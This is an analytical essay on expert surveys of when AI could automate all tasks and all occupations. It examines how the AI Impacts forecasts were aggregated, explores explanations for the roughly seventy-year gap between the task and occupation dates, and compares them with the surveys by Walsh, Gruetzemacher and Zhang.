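Forecasts can also be combined using the geometric mean of odds, which responds more strongly to forecasts near 0% or 100%. Two forecasts of 1% and 10% have an ordinary mean of 5.5% and a geometric mean of odds equivalent to a probability of 3.2%. If the lower forecast falls to 0.1%, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to the equivalent of 1.0%.

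Adamczewski could not apply this method directly, because in almost any year many of the curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and a single zero can make the whole result zero. A modified version first replaces extreme probabilities with less extreme ones. The ordinary mean gives roughly the same results as a version that treats everything below 10% as 10% and everything above 90% as 90%. Adamczewski considers this a drastic adjustment for a survey that asks people about 10% and 90% chances.

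Some critics suspect that people who type a number such as 5% mean something far smaller. They can point to a study by Karger and colleagues, in which members of the public gave vastly lower probabilities of human extinction from AI after seeing examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning. Grace answers that someone whose real estimate is 0.0001% would more naturally type 0 or 1 than 5, and that many respondents gave much higher numbers, which are hard to explain as attempts to express a tiny chance.

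That exchange concerns extinction, where the difference between 5% and 0.0001% is enormous. It matters less for automation dates, at least with the aggregation methods in use. Replacing one person's 1% with 0.0001% hardly changes the mean of several hundred probabilities and usually leaves the median where it was. If the answers were combined using the geometric mean of odds, the problem the critics suspect would be serious.

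### Answers of "never"

Some respondents in the fixed-probabilities format wrote "never" or "infinity" instead of a number of years. In 2022, the analysts replaced these answers with the longest time any other respondent gave. In 2023, they used 100 million years, and they report that the exact figure made no difference to the results. This would be expected when averaging probabilities, because a curve that starts to rise in 10,000 years and one that starts to rise in 100 million years are both at zero throughout this century.

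Averaging the years themselves would not give a useful forecast. In the 2023 data, the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation of labor was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. About one "never" in every 128 answers is enough to produce a mean that large.

People who answer "never" lower the mean of the probabilities. If Tomas had said that no machine could ever do the salesperson's job, the average of the three curves could not rise above 67%, however sure Priya and Dana were. The median would still be Dana's curve. In the published forecast for all occupations, a sizeable minority of very late or "never" answers holds the mean down in a similar way. When Adamczewski recalculated that forecast with the original method, it reached 20% in 2051 and 50% in 2110, close to the published 2116, but did not reach 80% until 2843.

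The fixed-years format doesn't let people answer "never". At least 15% of the people who answered the all-occupations question in this format gave a 0% chance for every year listed, up to 50 years ahead. Some may have meant "never" and others "in about 60 years". Their answers are identical, so the analyst chooses between these meanings by choosing which curve to use for the forecast.

### A split over all occupations

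Adamczewski also compared the individual curves for full automation of labor at particular years. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority gave very low probabilities and a small group gave high ones. For 2080 and 2100, the answers formed two big clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. A majority thought full automation was nearly certain by 2500, but a substantial minority did not. The HLMI answers also varied widely but never split so sharply into two groups.

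Two clusters of this kind appear when respondents are fairly sure of their dates but disagree with one another. A respondent who expects the event around 2060 gives it a probability close to 100% by 2100, and one who expects it around 2200 gives a probability close to 0%. The mean for 2100 is then near 50%, although few respondents gave a figure close to that.

The median can also mislead when about half of the respondents give probabilities near 0% and the rest near 100%, because the middle respondent belongs to one group or the other. As the forecast year gets later, respondents move from the low group to the high one, and the median jumps once slightly more than half have moved. The curve is therefore steepest, and appears to show the most confidence, where respondents are most divided.

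Some of the disagreement may come from the survey itself. Adamczewski concedes in a footnote that the answers vary so widely partly because they are so sensitive to framing, and that a purist might call expert opinion on these questions undefined or unstable. The figures for 2080 and 2100 are also extrapolated for everyone who answered in the fixed-years format.

The published charts can give a misleading impression of agreement. The narrow band around the average curve is a 95% confidence interval for the mean. With 774 respondents, the analysts can estimate the average opinion quite precisely even if hardly anyone holds it. Grace and colleagues point out that the band was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because the sample was larger, and that respondents' predictions had not converged. Adamczewski instead shades the area containing the middle half of the individual curves. A band containing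 95% of them would cover almost the whole chart.

### One date for tasks and occupations

Grace and colleagues have always reported HLMI and full automation of labor separately, but Adamczewski pooled them into a single forecast of when all tasks or occupations will be automatable. More people had answered the HLMI question, so Adamczewski resampled the occupation answers to give both questions equal weight, then fitted the flexible curves and took the median.

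| Forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks (HLMI), mean of curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations (FAOL), mean of curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Tasks and occupations pooled, median of curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The pooled forecast reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either of the separate forecasts. An average of two curves always lies between them, so pooling alone could not have produced the earlier date. It comes from the switch to the median, which also accounts for much of the forecast's apparent precision. The individual curves vary widely, with the middle half ranging from a 1% to a 60% chance for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

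The best argument for pooling is that the two questions seem to be about nearly the same event. Grace and colleagues write that once machines can do every task, they can presumably do every occupation or are close to being able to. On that view, the questions are two framings of one forecast, and choosing between them is arbitrary. Adamczewski adds that the published dates already combine the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats despite the large difference between them. Any objection to pooling on principle would apply to combining those formats too.

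Adamczewski also makes a practical argument, based on the expectation that most readers will remember one number whatever the researchers publish. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, and seven of them gave a date for HLMI or full automation of labor. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both, and none gave only the later date for occupations. This is a very small sample, but it suggests that people who read about the survey secondhand will mostly see the earlier date.

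The gap between the HLMI and occupation dates is only loosely comparable to the gap between the two question formats. Both formats ask about the same event in the same words, so their dates cannot differ because people are forecasting different things. The HLMI and occupation questions are worded differently, and respondents may have understood them as asking about different events. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap. If respondents did have different events in mind, the pooled curve blends two forecasts and gives the date of neither event.

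Definitions can move dates this much. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, says that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. In the 2023 survey, the wait for all occupations was almost four times the wait for all tasks. But Cotra is describing milestones that differ in difficulty, and it is hard to see how automating every occupation could be so much harder than automating every task.

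Pooling also requires a choice of weights, which the data don't determine. Equal weights are a natural convention. If Adamczewski had instead combined the answers without weighting them, HLMI would have supplied 69% of them and the pooled date would have been earlier. Someone who thought the occupation questions had made respondents consider real jobs more carefully could argue for giving HLMI less than half the weight.

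In December 2024, AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced Adamczewski's work, described it as an improvement on the earlier analysis and released the code for anyone to use. But the journal article, published ten months later, kept the gamma curves, the mean and the two separate dates.

For someone interested in occupations, the separate dates are more useful than the pooled median of 2073. The pooled figure is a reasonable summary for a reader who would otherwise see only 2047, but it hides a gap of more than sixty years between the answers to two similar questions. That gap is probably better evidence than any single year of how little the respondents knew about the timing. In the *FAQ*, Grace likewise treats the forecasts as rough estimates with little claim to high reliability, and suggests that the right response is often urgent, more dedicated analysis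 of the issues they raise rather than action based on the exact numbers. Grace still thinks the forecasts are worth collecting, because any AI policy implicitly depends on a guess about the future, and the guesses of many relatively well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision.

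## Why all tasks were dated about seventy years before all occupations

In 2023, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI) by 2047, but every occupation (full automation of labor, or FAOL) only by 2116. FAOL should come no later than HLMI. An occupation is either one complicated task or a collection of simpler ones, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation.

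It could well come earlier, because some tasks belong to no occupation. Playing an unfamiliar computer game about as well as a novice is one of the 39 tasks in the survey, and hardly anyone does it for a living. If machines failed at it, HLMI would have to wait but FAOL would not. For any year t, then,

P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t).

The aggregate forecasts break this rule at every level with published dates. FAOL is dated 10 years later than HLMI at the 10% level, 69 years later at 50%, and more than 700 years later at 80%.

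Deciding what to do next and noticing when a plan is failing are themselves tasks, so HLMI covers them. A worker's need to do them therefore doesn't make a job more than the sum of its tasks or justify dating occupations later. Cost doesn't justify the later date either, because if machines can do each task in a job for less than a worker would charge, they can do the whole job for less, provided that coordinating the machines counts as one of the tasks.

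Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to one question or the other, so the contradiction is between two groups, and no respondent necessarily held both views. Random assignment also means the gap in dates very probably came from the questions rather than from differences between the groups.

### The gap in the raw answers

The gap already appears in the figures respondents entered, so curve fitting and averaging did not create it. Adamczewski tabulated these figures for the 2023 survey. The table below shows the answers in the fixed-probabilities format, in years from 2023. "Early" and "late" are the 15th and 85th percentiles, so about 70% of the answers lie between them.

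| Chance | HLMI, early | HLMI, median | HLMI, late | FAOL, early | FAOL, median | FAOL, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 5 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| 50% | 7 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| 90% | 15 | 50 | 100 | 35 | 100 | 500 |

The median wait until a 50% chance was 20 years for all tasks and 70 years for all occupations. The 15th percentile for occupations was also 20 years. The 50-year gap between the medians is somewhat smaller than the 69-year gap in the published forecasts, which also include the fixed-years answers and are more sensitive to very late dates.

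The two groups differed most, proportionally, about the near future. The median wait for a 10% chance was eight times as long for occupations as for tasks, while the wait for a 90% chance was only twice as long. A good explanation therefore has to show why people thought even a small chance of FAOL was decades away.

The fixed-years answers have the same gap. The median probability of HLMI was 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40 years. For FAOL, the median was 2% within 20 years and 10% within 50 years.

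### From ten tasks to a whole job

A whole job should take longer to automate than a typical task in it because machines must be able to do every task, as in the earlier example of the salesperson's 24 tasks. If a job consists of ten tasks, each with a 90% chance of being feasible by 2040, the chance that machines can do all ten by then is about 35% when the outcomes are independent. The chance is 90% when the outcomes are fully dependent, so that whatever makes one task feasible makes them all feasible.

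In most jobs, the chances of automating different tasks are probably partly correlated. Suppose a job has ten tasks, and there is a 60% chance of a general advance that makes all of them feasible to automate. Without that advance, each task has an independent 75% chance. Each task then has a 90% chance overall (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75), but the chance for the whole job is about 62% (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75¹⁰).

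The same reasoning gives waiting times. Suppose each of n independent tasks follows Dana's gamma curve from the earlier example, F(t), which reaches 50% after about 10 years. The chance that machines can do all n tasks within t years is then F(t)ⁿ, which reaches 50% when F(t) equals 0.5 to the power of 1/n.

| Number of tasks | Years to a 50% chance for all, if independent | If fully dependent |
|---|---|---|
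| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 26 | 10 |
| 24 (O*NET's list for retail salespersons) | 33 | 10 |
| 19,000 (roughly all of O*NET) | 77 | 10 |

A surgeon's job should become automatable later than most of a surgeon's tasks, because the job requires all of them. But this cannot explain why all occupations were dated later than all tasks, because HLMI also requires every task. If O*NET's 923 occupations consist of its 19,000 tasks, the last occupation will become automatable on the same day as the last task, whether that takes 10 years or 77.

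A respondent asked about "every task" may picture a typical task, or a fairly hard one, and forget that the date depends on the hardest. The HLMI forecast has a small inconsistency of this kind. Respondents forecast HLMI in 24 years, but they gave 27 years for one of the 39 individual tasks, solving a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics. Each participant received only four of the 39 tasks, so about nine in ten never saw that one. Moving HLMI later to match it would close only three years of the gap. FAOL, however, was forecast later than all four named occupations, as it should be.

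### Writing a paper and being a researcher

Respondents' forecasts about their own work contain a smaller gap of the same kind. They dated the automation of the occupation of AI researcher more than a decade after that of carrying out a study and writing a publishable paper. They expected easier research tasks to be automatable even sooner, giving machines at least an even chance of being able to fine-tune an open language model by 2028 and an even chance of being able to replicate a published machine learning study by about 2035.

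This comparison is useful because the questions about the paper and the occupation differ in fewer ways than the questions about HLMI and FAOL. Neither included the instruction to assume that science would continue without disruption, and neither was about "every" task or "all" occupations. Machine learning research also involves very little physical work.

Some of the delay between the task and the job is reasonable. In the task, someone else supplies the research question, whereas a researcher also has to choose questions, supervise students and get funding for computers. The standard for the occupation was also higher, because the definition for individual tasks set no limit on cost. If the job consisted of ten independent tasks, each with the same 19-year wait as the paper and a curve of the same shape as Dana's, the wait for all ten would be about 50 years, until 2073. A consistent forecaster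 could easily put the paper in 2042 and the job in the 2050s or 2060s.

A consistent forecaster could not expect machines to be able to do every task by 2047 but AI research and surgery only after 2053, as respondents did. Part of the contradiction therefore appears even when people forecast single jobs rather than all occupations together. In 2016, respondents consistently placed surgery (2053) before HLMI (2061), but they already placed AI research after HLMI.

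### What counts as a task

Respondents may have understood a task as something short and well specified, like the items on the survey's list. Several of those items start from a one-sentence description or a set of specifications and end in a product that someone can check. Many jobs are less clearly defined. For example, the head of a laboratory is responsible for results that nobody has specified in advance, and much of the work is finding out what needs doing. On this reading, machines could do "every task" and still be unable to run a laboratory, so the dates for all tasks (2047) and all occupations (2116) would refer to different events.

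The forecasts for AI research fit this explanation, since the dates get later as the work becomes less well specified. The questionnaire also did little to prevent the narrow reading. Its definition of FAOL called a whole occupation "the task", but people who answered the HLMI question never saw that definition. In the journal article, Grace and colleagues accept that participants may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the researchers do.

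Projections from progress in respondents' own areas of AI have a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI. This also suggests that questions about what the technology can do produce dates about two decades away, much earlier than questions about jobs do. The comparison is loose, though, because an "area" can be a method, such as reinforcement learning, and nobody knows how many areas must reach human level before machines can do every task.

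The main problem with the narrow reading is the size of the gap. Someone who held this view would have to expect machines to master every well-specified piece of work and then take seventy more years to learn the rest. Respondents did not seem to expect such a long delay when asked about the period after HLMI. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans across all professions within 30 years of HLMI. If HLMI arrived in 2047, there would be better than even odds of machines far more capable than FAOL requires by 2077, 39 years before the FAOL date. The comparison is rough because HLMI itself had only a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, and machines could be vastly better than people but too expensive.

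Respondents may also have thought of tasks as purely mental and counted physical work only for occupations. Grace and colleagues suggested this in the 2024 preprint, based on their experience of testing the questions, but left it out of the journal article. The survey's other results are evidence against it. Respondents expected machines to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, and to fold laundry, assemble LEGO sets and beat the fastest runners over 5 kilometres within about ten. They expected all of these before HLMI, so including physical work should hardly have delayed its date. The longest waits on the list were for mathematics. When participants named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they also mostly chose fields with little manual work. The best evidence that respondents did misread the questions this way is the late date they gave for surgery.

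### Feasibility read as adoption

"Full automation of labor" sounds like it means an economy in which nobody works. Despite the instruction to think about feasibility, a respondent could easily have estimated when employers would replace everyone. The preprint mentions this possibility too, and at least one later publication has made the same mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, says FAOL "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", although the survey's definition excluded deployment.

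If respondents were thinking about when employers would adopt automation, very late dates would make sense, because even the slowest employer in the most reluctant trade would have to adopt it before all occupations were automated.

However, the respondents' other answers do not look like adoption dates. They gave truck driving a 50% chance of being fully automatable within about 12 years, which would leave very little time to perfect the machines and then replace the lorries already on the road. They also do not seem to have thought about feasibility for the named jobs and then switched to adoption for the question about all labor. Their dates were already very late before they reached that question. In 2016 the median wait for FAOL was equal or nearly equal to the wait for the "last occupation", which they had dated just before, and a switch to adoption should have made FAOL much later.

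The predicted wait also fell by similar amounts in both forecasts between 2022 and 2023, by about 32 years for the last occupation and about 38 years for FAOL. Some respondents probably did think about adoption, but they are unlikely to account for most of the gap.

### The clause about disruption

Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption". If many researchers expected a war, a pandemic or a ban to halt progress in AI, they would have given later dates for FAOL than for HLMI.

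The raw answers make it possible to work out how much disruption they would have had to expect. If FAOL comes no later than HLMI in a world without disruption, then

P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(no disruption by t) × P(HLMI by t, given no disruption).

Respondents in 2023 gave mean probabilities of 6.0% for FAOL and 18.3% for HLMI within 10 years. The chance of no disruption could therefore be at most 6.0 divided by 18.3, or 33%, so the average respondent would have had to believe that a major disruption to science was at least 67% likely by 2033. The 20-year means, 12.3% and 34.7%, imply at least a 65% chance of disruption by 2043.

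AI researchers' answers about particular jobs suggest that they were not that gloomy. The question about retail salespersons did not rule out disruption either, yet the median respondent in the fixed-years format gave a 90% chance that the job would be automatable within 50 years. Disruption could explain the FAOL dates only if respondents expected it to come after machines could do sales work but before they could do the harder jobs. The clause may have moved some people's dates by a few years, but it can't account for most of the gap.

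### Thinking first about hard jobs

Respondents answered the question about full automation of labor (FAOL) only after estimating when the four named occupations and the last occupation would be fully automatable. For the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), they were not asked to name the hardest task imaginable.

Naming a very hard job first is a sensible way to estimate when all occupations will be automatable, and the 2016 respondents seem to have done this. If this explanation is right, the occupation group made the more careful forecast. The HLMI group might also have given dates in the next century if they had first thought of a task that could take that long to automate.

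The order of the questions can only be part of the explanation. Surgeon was second on the list in the 2016 questionnaire, straight after truck driver, which respondents expected to be automatable quite soon. If the order was the same in 2023, respondents dated surgery later than HLMI before they had considered any harder job. The words "surgeon" and "fully automatable" were apparently enough to produce a late date. Having to name a last occupation is probably the best available explanation for the remaining gap between the dates for single jobs and the date for all of them, and it doesn't require anyone to have misread the question.

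Analysts could test part of this explanation with the answers Grace and colleagues have released. The same people dated both the last occupation and FAOL, so it should be easy to check how often the two dates match. A match would not prove that the first answer caused the second, since someone who expects slow progress will give late dates for both. But if the dates rarely matched, the explanation would be doubtful.

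### Reluctance to imagine total automation

Some respondents may have resisted the idea that machines could do every occupation, since that would include chief executives, judges, government ministers and AI researchers, and it is unclear what people would still be in charge of. "Every task" has the same implication, but it is easier to overlook. Respondents skipped the question about AI researchers more often than any other, which may be a small sign of this discomfort, though the question may just have been difficult to answer.

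Very few people in either group answered "never". Because the analysts entered that answer as 100 million years, the means show roughly how many people gave it. If half of the occupation group used the fixed-probabilities format, about three "never" answers would produce the mean wait for a 50% chance of FAOL. The equivalent mean for HLMI was far too low to include even one. For a 90% chance, the means imply about four "never" answers in each group, though the HLMI group was more than twice as large.

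Reluctance could also have led people to give very late dates, but it would have to have affected most of the occupation group. If only a small minority had pushed their dates back and everyone else had answered as the HLMI group did, the early answers would have changed very little. But the 15th percentile for a 50% chance was 20 years in the occupation group, compared with 7 years in the HLMI group, whose median was 20 years. If the unaffected people also had a median of 20 years, half of them would make up the earliest 15% of the occupation group's answers, so they would be only about 30% of the group. The other 70% would all have pushed their dates back. Perhaps they did, but reluctance that widespread is difficult to tell apart from an ordinary opinion that some jobs are very hard to automate.

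### The date that writers choose

In Adamczewski's small sample, most articles that gave a date mentioned only the one for HLMI. These included papers on catastrophic risk, interest rates, law, and people's willingness to use AI for self-improvement. The one article that gave both dates was about the malicious use of AI.

HLMI is a natural choice for an article about AI in general, and it also agrees better with other forecasts. Grace and colleagues compared their results with several judgment-based forecasts of general or transformative AI made between 2021 and 2023, whose median years ranged from 2039 to 2060. The HLMI date of 2047 falls inside that range, but the 2116 date for all occupations is far outside it. A writer who quotes only HLMI therefore leaves out the result that disagrees with other forecasts and the best evidence that respondents' dates depend on the wording of the question.

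The omission matters more in writing about jobs, because the FAOL question was the one about jobs. Giving both dates is better, but only if they are defined correctly. A reader of *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which gives both, could conclude that researchers expect employers to take about 70 years to adopt machines that can already do everything, but Grace and colleagues never asked them about adoption.

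### An experiment to separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts that a different change to the questionnaire would narrow the gap.

| Explanation | Change to the questionnaire | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow reading of "task" | Tell the HLMI group that running a company counts as a task | HLMI moves later |
| Mental work only | Tell the HLMI group that physical work counts | HLMI moves later |
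| Adoption | Ask the FAOL group for separate dates for feasibility and adoption | The feasibility date is earlier than the usual FAOL date |
| Disruption | Add the clause to the FAOL question | FAOL moves earlier |
| Hard examples | Ask the HLMI group to name and date the hardest task first, and remove the job questions before FAOL | HLMI moves later and FAOL earlier |
| Reluctance | Leave out occupations with authority over other people | FAOL moves earlier |

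Researchers could test several of these together by randomly assigning each participant a question about tasks or occupations, with or without the disruption clause, and with or without first naming a hardest example, which makes eight versions. With as many participants as gave usable answers about HLMI and FAOL in 2023, each version would have about 311 respondents, and each of the three changes could be tested by comparing two groups of more than 1,200 people. Grace and colleagues detected a 38-year change in the FAOL forecast with only about 100 people in the smaller group, so this experiment should easily detect anything responsible for most of the gap. Everyone would answer in the fixed-probabilities format to avoid noise from differences between formats.

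The random design would also show whether the effect of one cause depends on another. For example, naming a hardest example might change forecasts much more for occupations than for tasks, where it might have very little effect, if people can easily think of a job that will last a century but can't think of a task that will.

After answering one question, participants could answer the other and see their two dates side by side. Some would probably notice the contradiction and change a date. If most people brought the dates together, the original gap would look like a framing effect. If they kept the dates far apart, their reasons would help show how they understand "task" and "occupation". Asking the second question only after the first would keep it from influencing the first answers, so those could still be compared between groups.

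No published study since 2025 appears to have run an experiment like this. AI Impacts keeps its questions almost the same across surveys to track changes over time, so the unpublished results of the fourth survey will probably provide a new measurement of the gap but not an explanation for it.

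## Surveys that asked about lists of jobs or shares of paid work

The dates for HLMI and FAOL depend on whatever respondents think machines will master last. Between 2017 and 2019, three other research teams asked similar people less demanding questions. Their surveys predate ChatGPT, so the dates they produced are now mainly of historical interest, but they help show how much of a long forecast comes from the last few per cent of work.

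### Yes or no for seventy jobs

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, ran the earliest of these surveys in January and February 2017. For *Expert and Non-expert Opinion About Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2018), he asked three groups to classify each of 70 occupations as at risk or not at risk of automation within two decades. The list came from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, whose workshop had already labelled 37 of the jobs as at risk. Each job title linked to a description of the work, unlike the job titles in the AI researcher surveys.

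The AI experts had published at two leading AI conferences, and the robotics experts had published at a robotics conference or were fellows of a professional society. The non-experts were readers of The Conversation, a news website with articles by academics. Walsh also asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a computer that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

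| Group | People | Mean jobs marked at risk | Median jobs marked | 10% chance of human-level machines | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 200 | 31.1 | 33 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 101 | 29.0 | 29 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Readers | 473 | 36.5 | 37 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The readers marked about six more jobs than the experts, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The difference between the two expert groups could easily be due to chance. Opinion also varied a lot within each group. If the counts roughly followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader would have marked more jobs than a randomly chosen AI expert only about 64% of the time.

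The experts and readers disagreed most about professional jobs. Among the experts, 12% thought the job of economist was likely to be automated within two decades, compared with 39% of the readers. The figures were 6% and 33% for electrical engineers, 31% and 54% for technical writers, and 6% and 30% for civil engineers. For lawyers, physicians and surgeons, the gap was around 20 percentage points. Walsh sided with the experts on technical writers, arguing that programs at the time could produce short news reports but not long, detailed documents.

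Each of these percentages is the share of experts who marked a job, not the probability that it will be automated. If every expert had thought there was a 40% chance of automating the economist's job by 2037, probably none would have marked it, and the result would have been 0%. If they had all put the chance at 60%, the result would have been close to 100%. A yes-or-no label doesn't record how likely an expert thought automation was. It also treats a job that someone expects to be automated in 2038 the same as one they expect to last for centuries.

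Walsh (2023) wrote in *More than programming* that the non-experts had agreed almost exactly with the original labels, while the experts had marked about 20% fewer jobs. The agreement is weaker evidence for the labels than it seems. The non-experts found the questionnaire through an article by Walsh, so they had just read about a poker program beating top players and about Frey and Osborne's report on automation. The 2018 article also compares only the number of jobs marked, and two people can each mark 37 jobs without choosing the same ones.

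People who marked more jobs tended to give earlier dates for human-level machines, so the two kinds of answer were at least consistent. The latest dates in the table, 2109 and 2118, are less exact than they look. Respondents chose from a list that ran from 2025 to 2100, followed by "after 2100" and "never". The experts' medians for a 90% chance fell beyond 2100, so those two years depend on how Walsh estimated dates past the end of the list.

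The Pew Research Center used a similar list in surveys of AI experts and the US public, but asked whether AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), 62% of the experts and 33% of the public expected fewer jobs for truck drivers. For software engineers, the figures were 50% of the experts, as NBC Miami reported, and 48% of the public. The experts' greater expectation of disruption for truck drivers is the reverse of Walsh's results for the jobs on which his groups differed most.

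### Dates for half, 90% and 99% of paid tasks

In the summer of 2018, Ross Gruetzemacher and two colleagues at Auburn University approached randomly selected people at three AI conferences. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports that 164 of them completed the questionnaire, including 45 from a conference on human-level AI. The questions were about "all unique tasks that humans are currently paid to do". To distinguish tasks from jobs, the instructions gave the example of a lawyer, whom AI might not replace even if it could do half of the lawyer's tasks.

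Respondents first estimated the share of these tasks that AI could feasibly do. The median was 21.5% at the time of the survey, 40% in five years and 60% in ten, although individual answers ranged from almost nothing to almost everything. Respondents then estimated how many years it would be until there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AI systems could together do a given share of the tasks at least as well as a typical human.

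| Share of paid tasks | Years to a 10% chance | Years to a 50% chance | Years to a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 99% | 25 | 50 | 99 |

With 2018 as the starting year, the forecasts give a 50% chance that half of all tasks will be automatable by 2028, 90% of tasks by 2043 and 99% of tasks by 2068. Going from half to 90% takes 15 years, or about four and a half months per percentage point. Going from 90% to 99% takes 25 years, or almost three years per point.

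Nobody gave a date for 100%. In the median forecasts, the share of tasks not done by machines falls from 10% after 25 years to 1% after 50. If it kept falling tenfold every 25 years, about 19 of O*NET's roughly 19,000 tasks would remain after 75 years and two after 100, in 2118. The respondents might have rejected this extrapolation from two medians, but someone could consistently expect machines to do 99% of tasks by the 2060s and the last one only in the next century.

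Requiring a single system to do all the work made much less difference than raising the share of tasks. The median time until a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of tasks rose from 25 to 32.5 years, while the median for 99% of tasks stayed at 50 years.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues treated any answer above 5,000 years as "never" and left it out of the calculations, which probably made the dates earlier. Fifteen people gave such answers for 99% of tasks, but only six for 90% and five for 50%. Counting the 15 as the latest answers would move the median for 99% to about the 55th percentile of the answers they had kept, so the date would be a little later at most.

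The survey also included people at the human-level AI conference, who made up more than a quarter of the sample, a much larger share than such specialists have of the field. The published article, *Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2020), reports that their median forecast for 90% of tasks was 15 years, compared with 25 for the whole sample. Forecasts differed clearly between conferences for 90% and 99% of tasks, but less so for 50%.

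The article's abstract also gives 15 years for a 10% chance of automating 99% of tasks, but the preprint gives 25. In the preprint, 15 years is the figure for a single system that can do 90% of tasks, so the abstract's figure may come from the wrong column.

### A threshold of more than 90%

For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues contacted all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of the two conferences that Grace and colleagues had used in 2016. They did so in the autumn of 2019 and received 524 responses, of which 289 contained a usable forecast of human-level machine intelligence. They defined this as machines collectively outdoing the median paid worker of 2019 at more than 90% of all economically relevant tasks. The tasks were those in O*NET, except any that law or culture reserves for humans.

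The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2034, 50% by 2060 and 90% by 2107. Zhang and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers, then combined the curves by taking their median shape and median scale. For the 2016 survey, the same method gave a 50% chance by 2058, while Grace and colleagues had got 2061 by averaging probabilities.

The new definition should have been easier to meet, because it allowed machines to fail at up to a tenth of tasks and didn't require them to be cheaper than people. Yet the date was two years later than in 2016, a difference well within chance. The surveys so far can be compared by how much work they covered:

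| What machines can do | Who answered | Year of a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of paid tasks | Conference attendees, 2018 | 2028 |
| Most professions | Walsh's AI experts, 2017 | 2061 |
| 90% of paid tasks | Conference attendees, 2018 | 2043 |
| More than 90% of O*NET tasks | Zhang and colleagues' new sample, 2019 | 2060 |
| 99% of paid tasks | Conference attendees, 2018 | 2068 |
| Every task | Grace and colleagues' sample, 2016 | 2058 or 2061, depending on the method |

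The conference attendees, who saw all three shares in ascending order, gave dates that differed by 40 years across those shares, while the other groups, each of which saw a single threshold, gave nearly the same date whatever the threshold. AI experts gave the same year for most professions as a similar group had given for every task. The attendees' date for 99% of tasks was even later than the 2016 respondents' date for all tasks.

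The most likely explanation is that people who see only one threshold take "most", "more than 90%" and "every" to mean roughly the same thing, a machine about as capable as a person. People who are asked about several shares have to think about what work would be left over. This fits the suggestion that the 2016 and 2023 respondents gave early dates for HLMI partly because nothing had prompted them to think of the hardest task. It is not proof, because the groups also differed in other ways.

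Some of those differences help to explain why the attendees gave 2043 for 90% of tasks and Zhang's respondents gave 2060 for slightly more than 90%. The attendees all answered in the fixed-probabilities format, which tends to produce earlier dates, while Zhang and colleagues split their sample between both formats. They found the usual effect and described the waits in the fixed-probabilities format as 57% shorter. However, their regression used the logarithm of the wait, so its coefficient of −0.57 means a wait about 43% shorter.

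Each of Zhang's respondents also forecast when machines would reach three milestones, such as writing a bestselling novel or folding laundry. People who expected these milestones early were no more likely to expect human-level machines, able to do almost all tasks, to arrive early. With only three milestones per person, the answers may have been too noisy to reveal a connection. Respondents also may not have based their forecasts for almost all tasks on their views about individual tasks.

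### The same researchers three years later

Zhang and colleagues also wrote to all 352 people who had responded in 2016, and could match 49 of them to their earlier HLMI forecasts. They gave these people the 2016 definition, which covered every task and required lower cost, and used the same question format so that the forecasts could be compared fairly. The combined forecast for a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076. The wait grew from 46 years to 57, when it would have shrunk by three years if the forecast date had not changed.

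With so few people, a change of this size could be due to chance, and the tests found no significant difference. The answers to the two formats also conflict.

| Format and question | Median in 2016 | Median in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities (27 people): years to a 10% chance | 17 | 20 |
| Fixed probabilities: years to a 50% chance | 47 | 40 |
| Fixed probabilities: years to a 90% chance | 97 | 100 |
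| Fixed years (22 people): chance within 10 years | 2% | 1% |
| Fixed years: chance within 20 years | 10% | 4% |
| Fixed years: chance within 40 years | 22% | 10% |

In the fixed-probabilities format, the median date for a 50% chance moved slightly earlier, from about 2063 to 2059, and a test found no sign of change (p = 0.86). Nearly all of the delay came from the 22 people in the fixed-years format, whose median probability for the next 40 years fell by more than half (p = 0.03). Interpreting the move to 2076 as a change of mind among AI researchers therefore means relying on those 22 people and one question format.

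In 2019 the re-asked group expected every task to be automatable by 2076, while the new sample expected more than 90% of tasks to be automatable by 2060, 16 years earlier. In 2016 the same 49 people had given a date only 4 years later than the full sample's on an identical question. The other 12 years could be the effect of the higher threshold, which the main comparison would have hidden if opinion had become more cautious since 2016. They could equally be noise. Zhang and colleagues could have distinguished these explanations by randomly assigning the definitions within the new sample.

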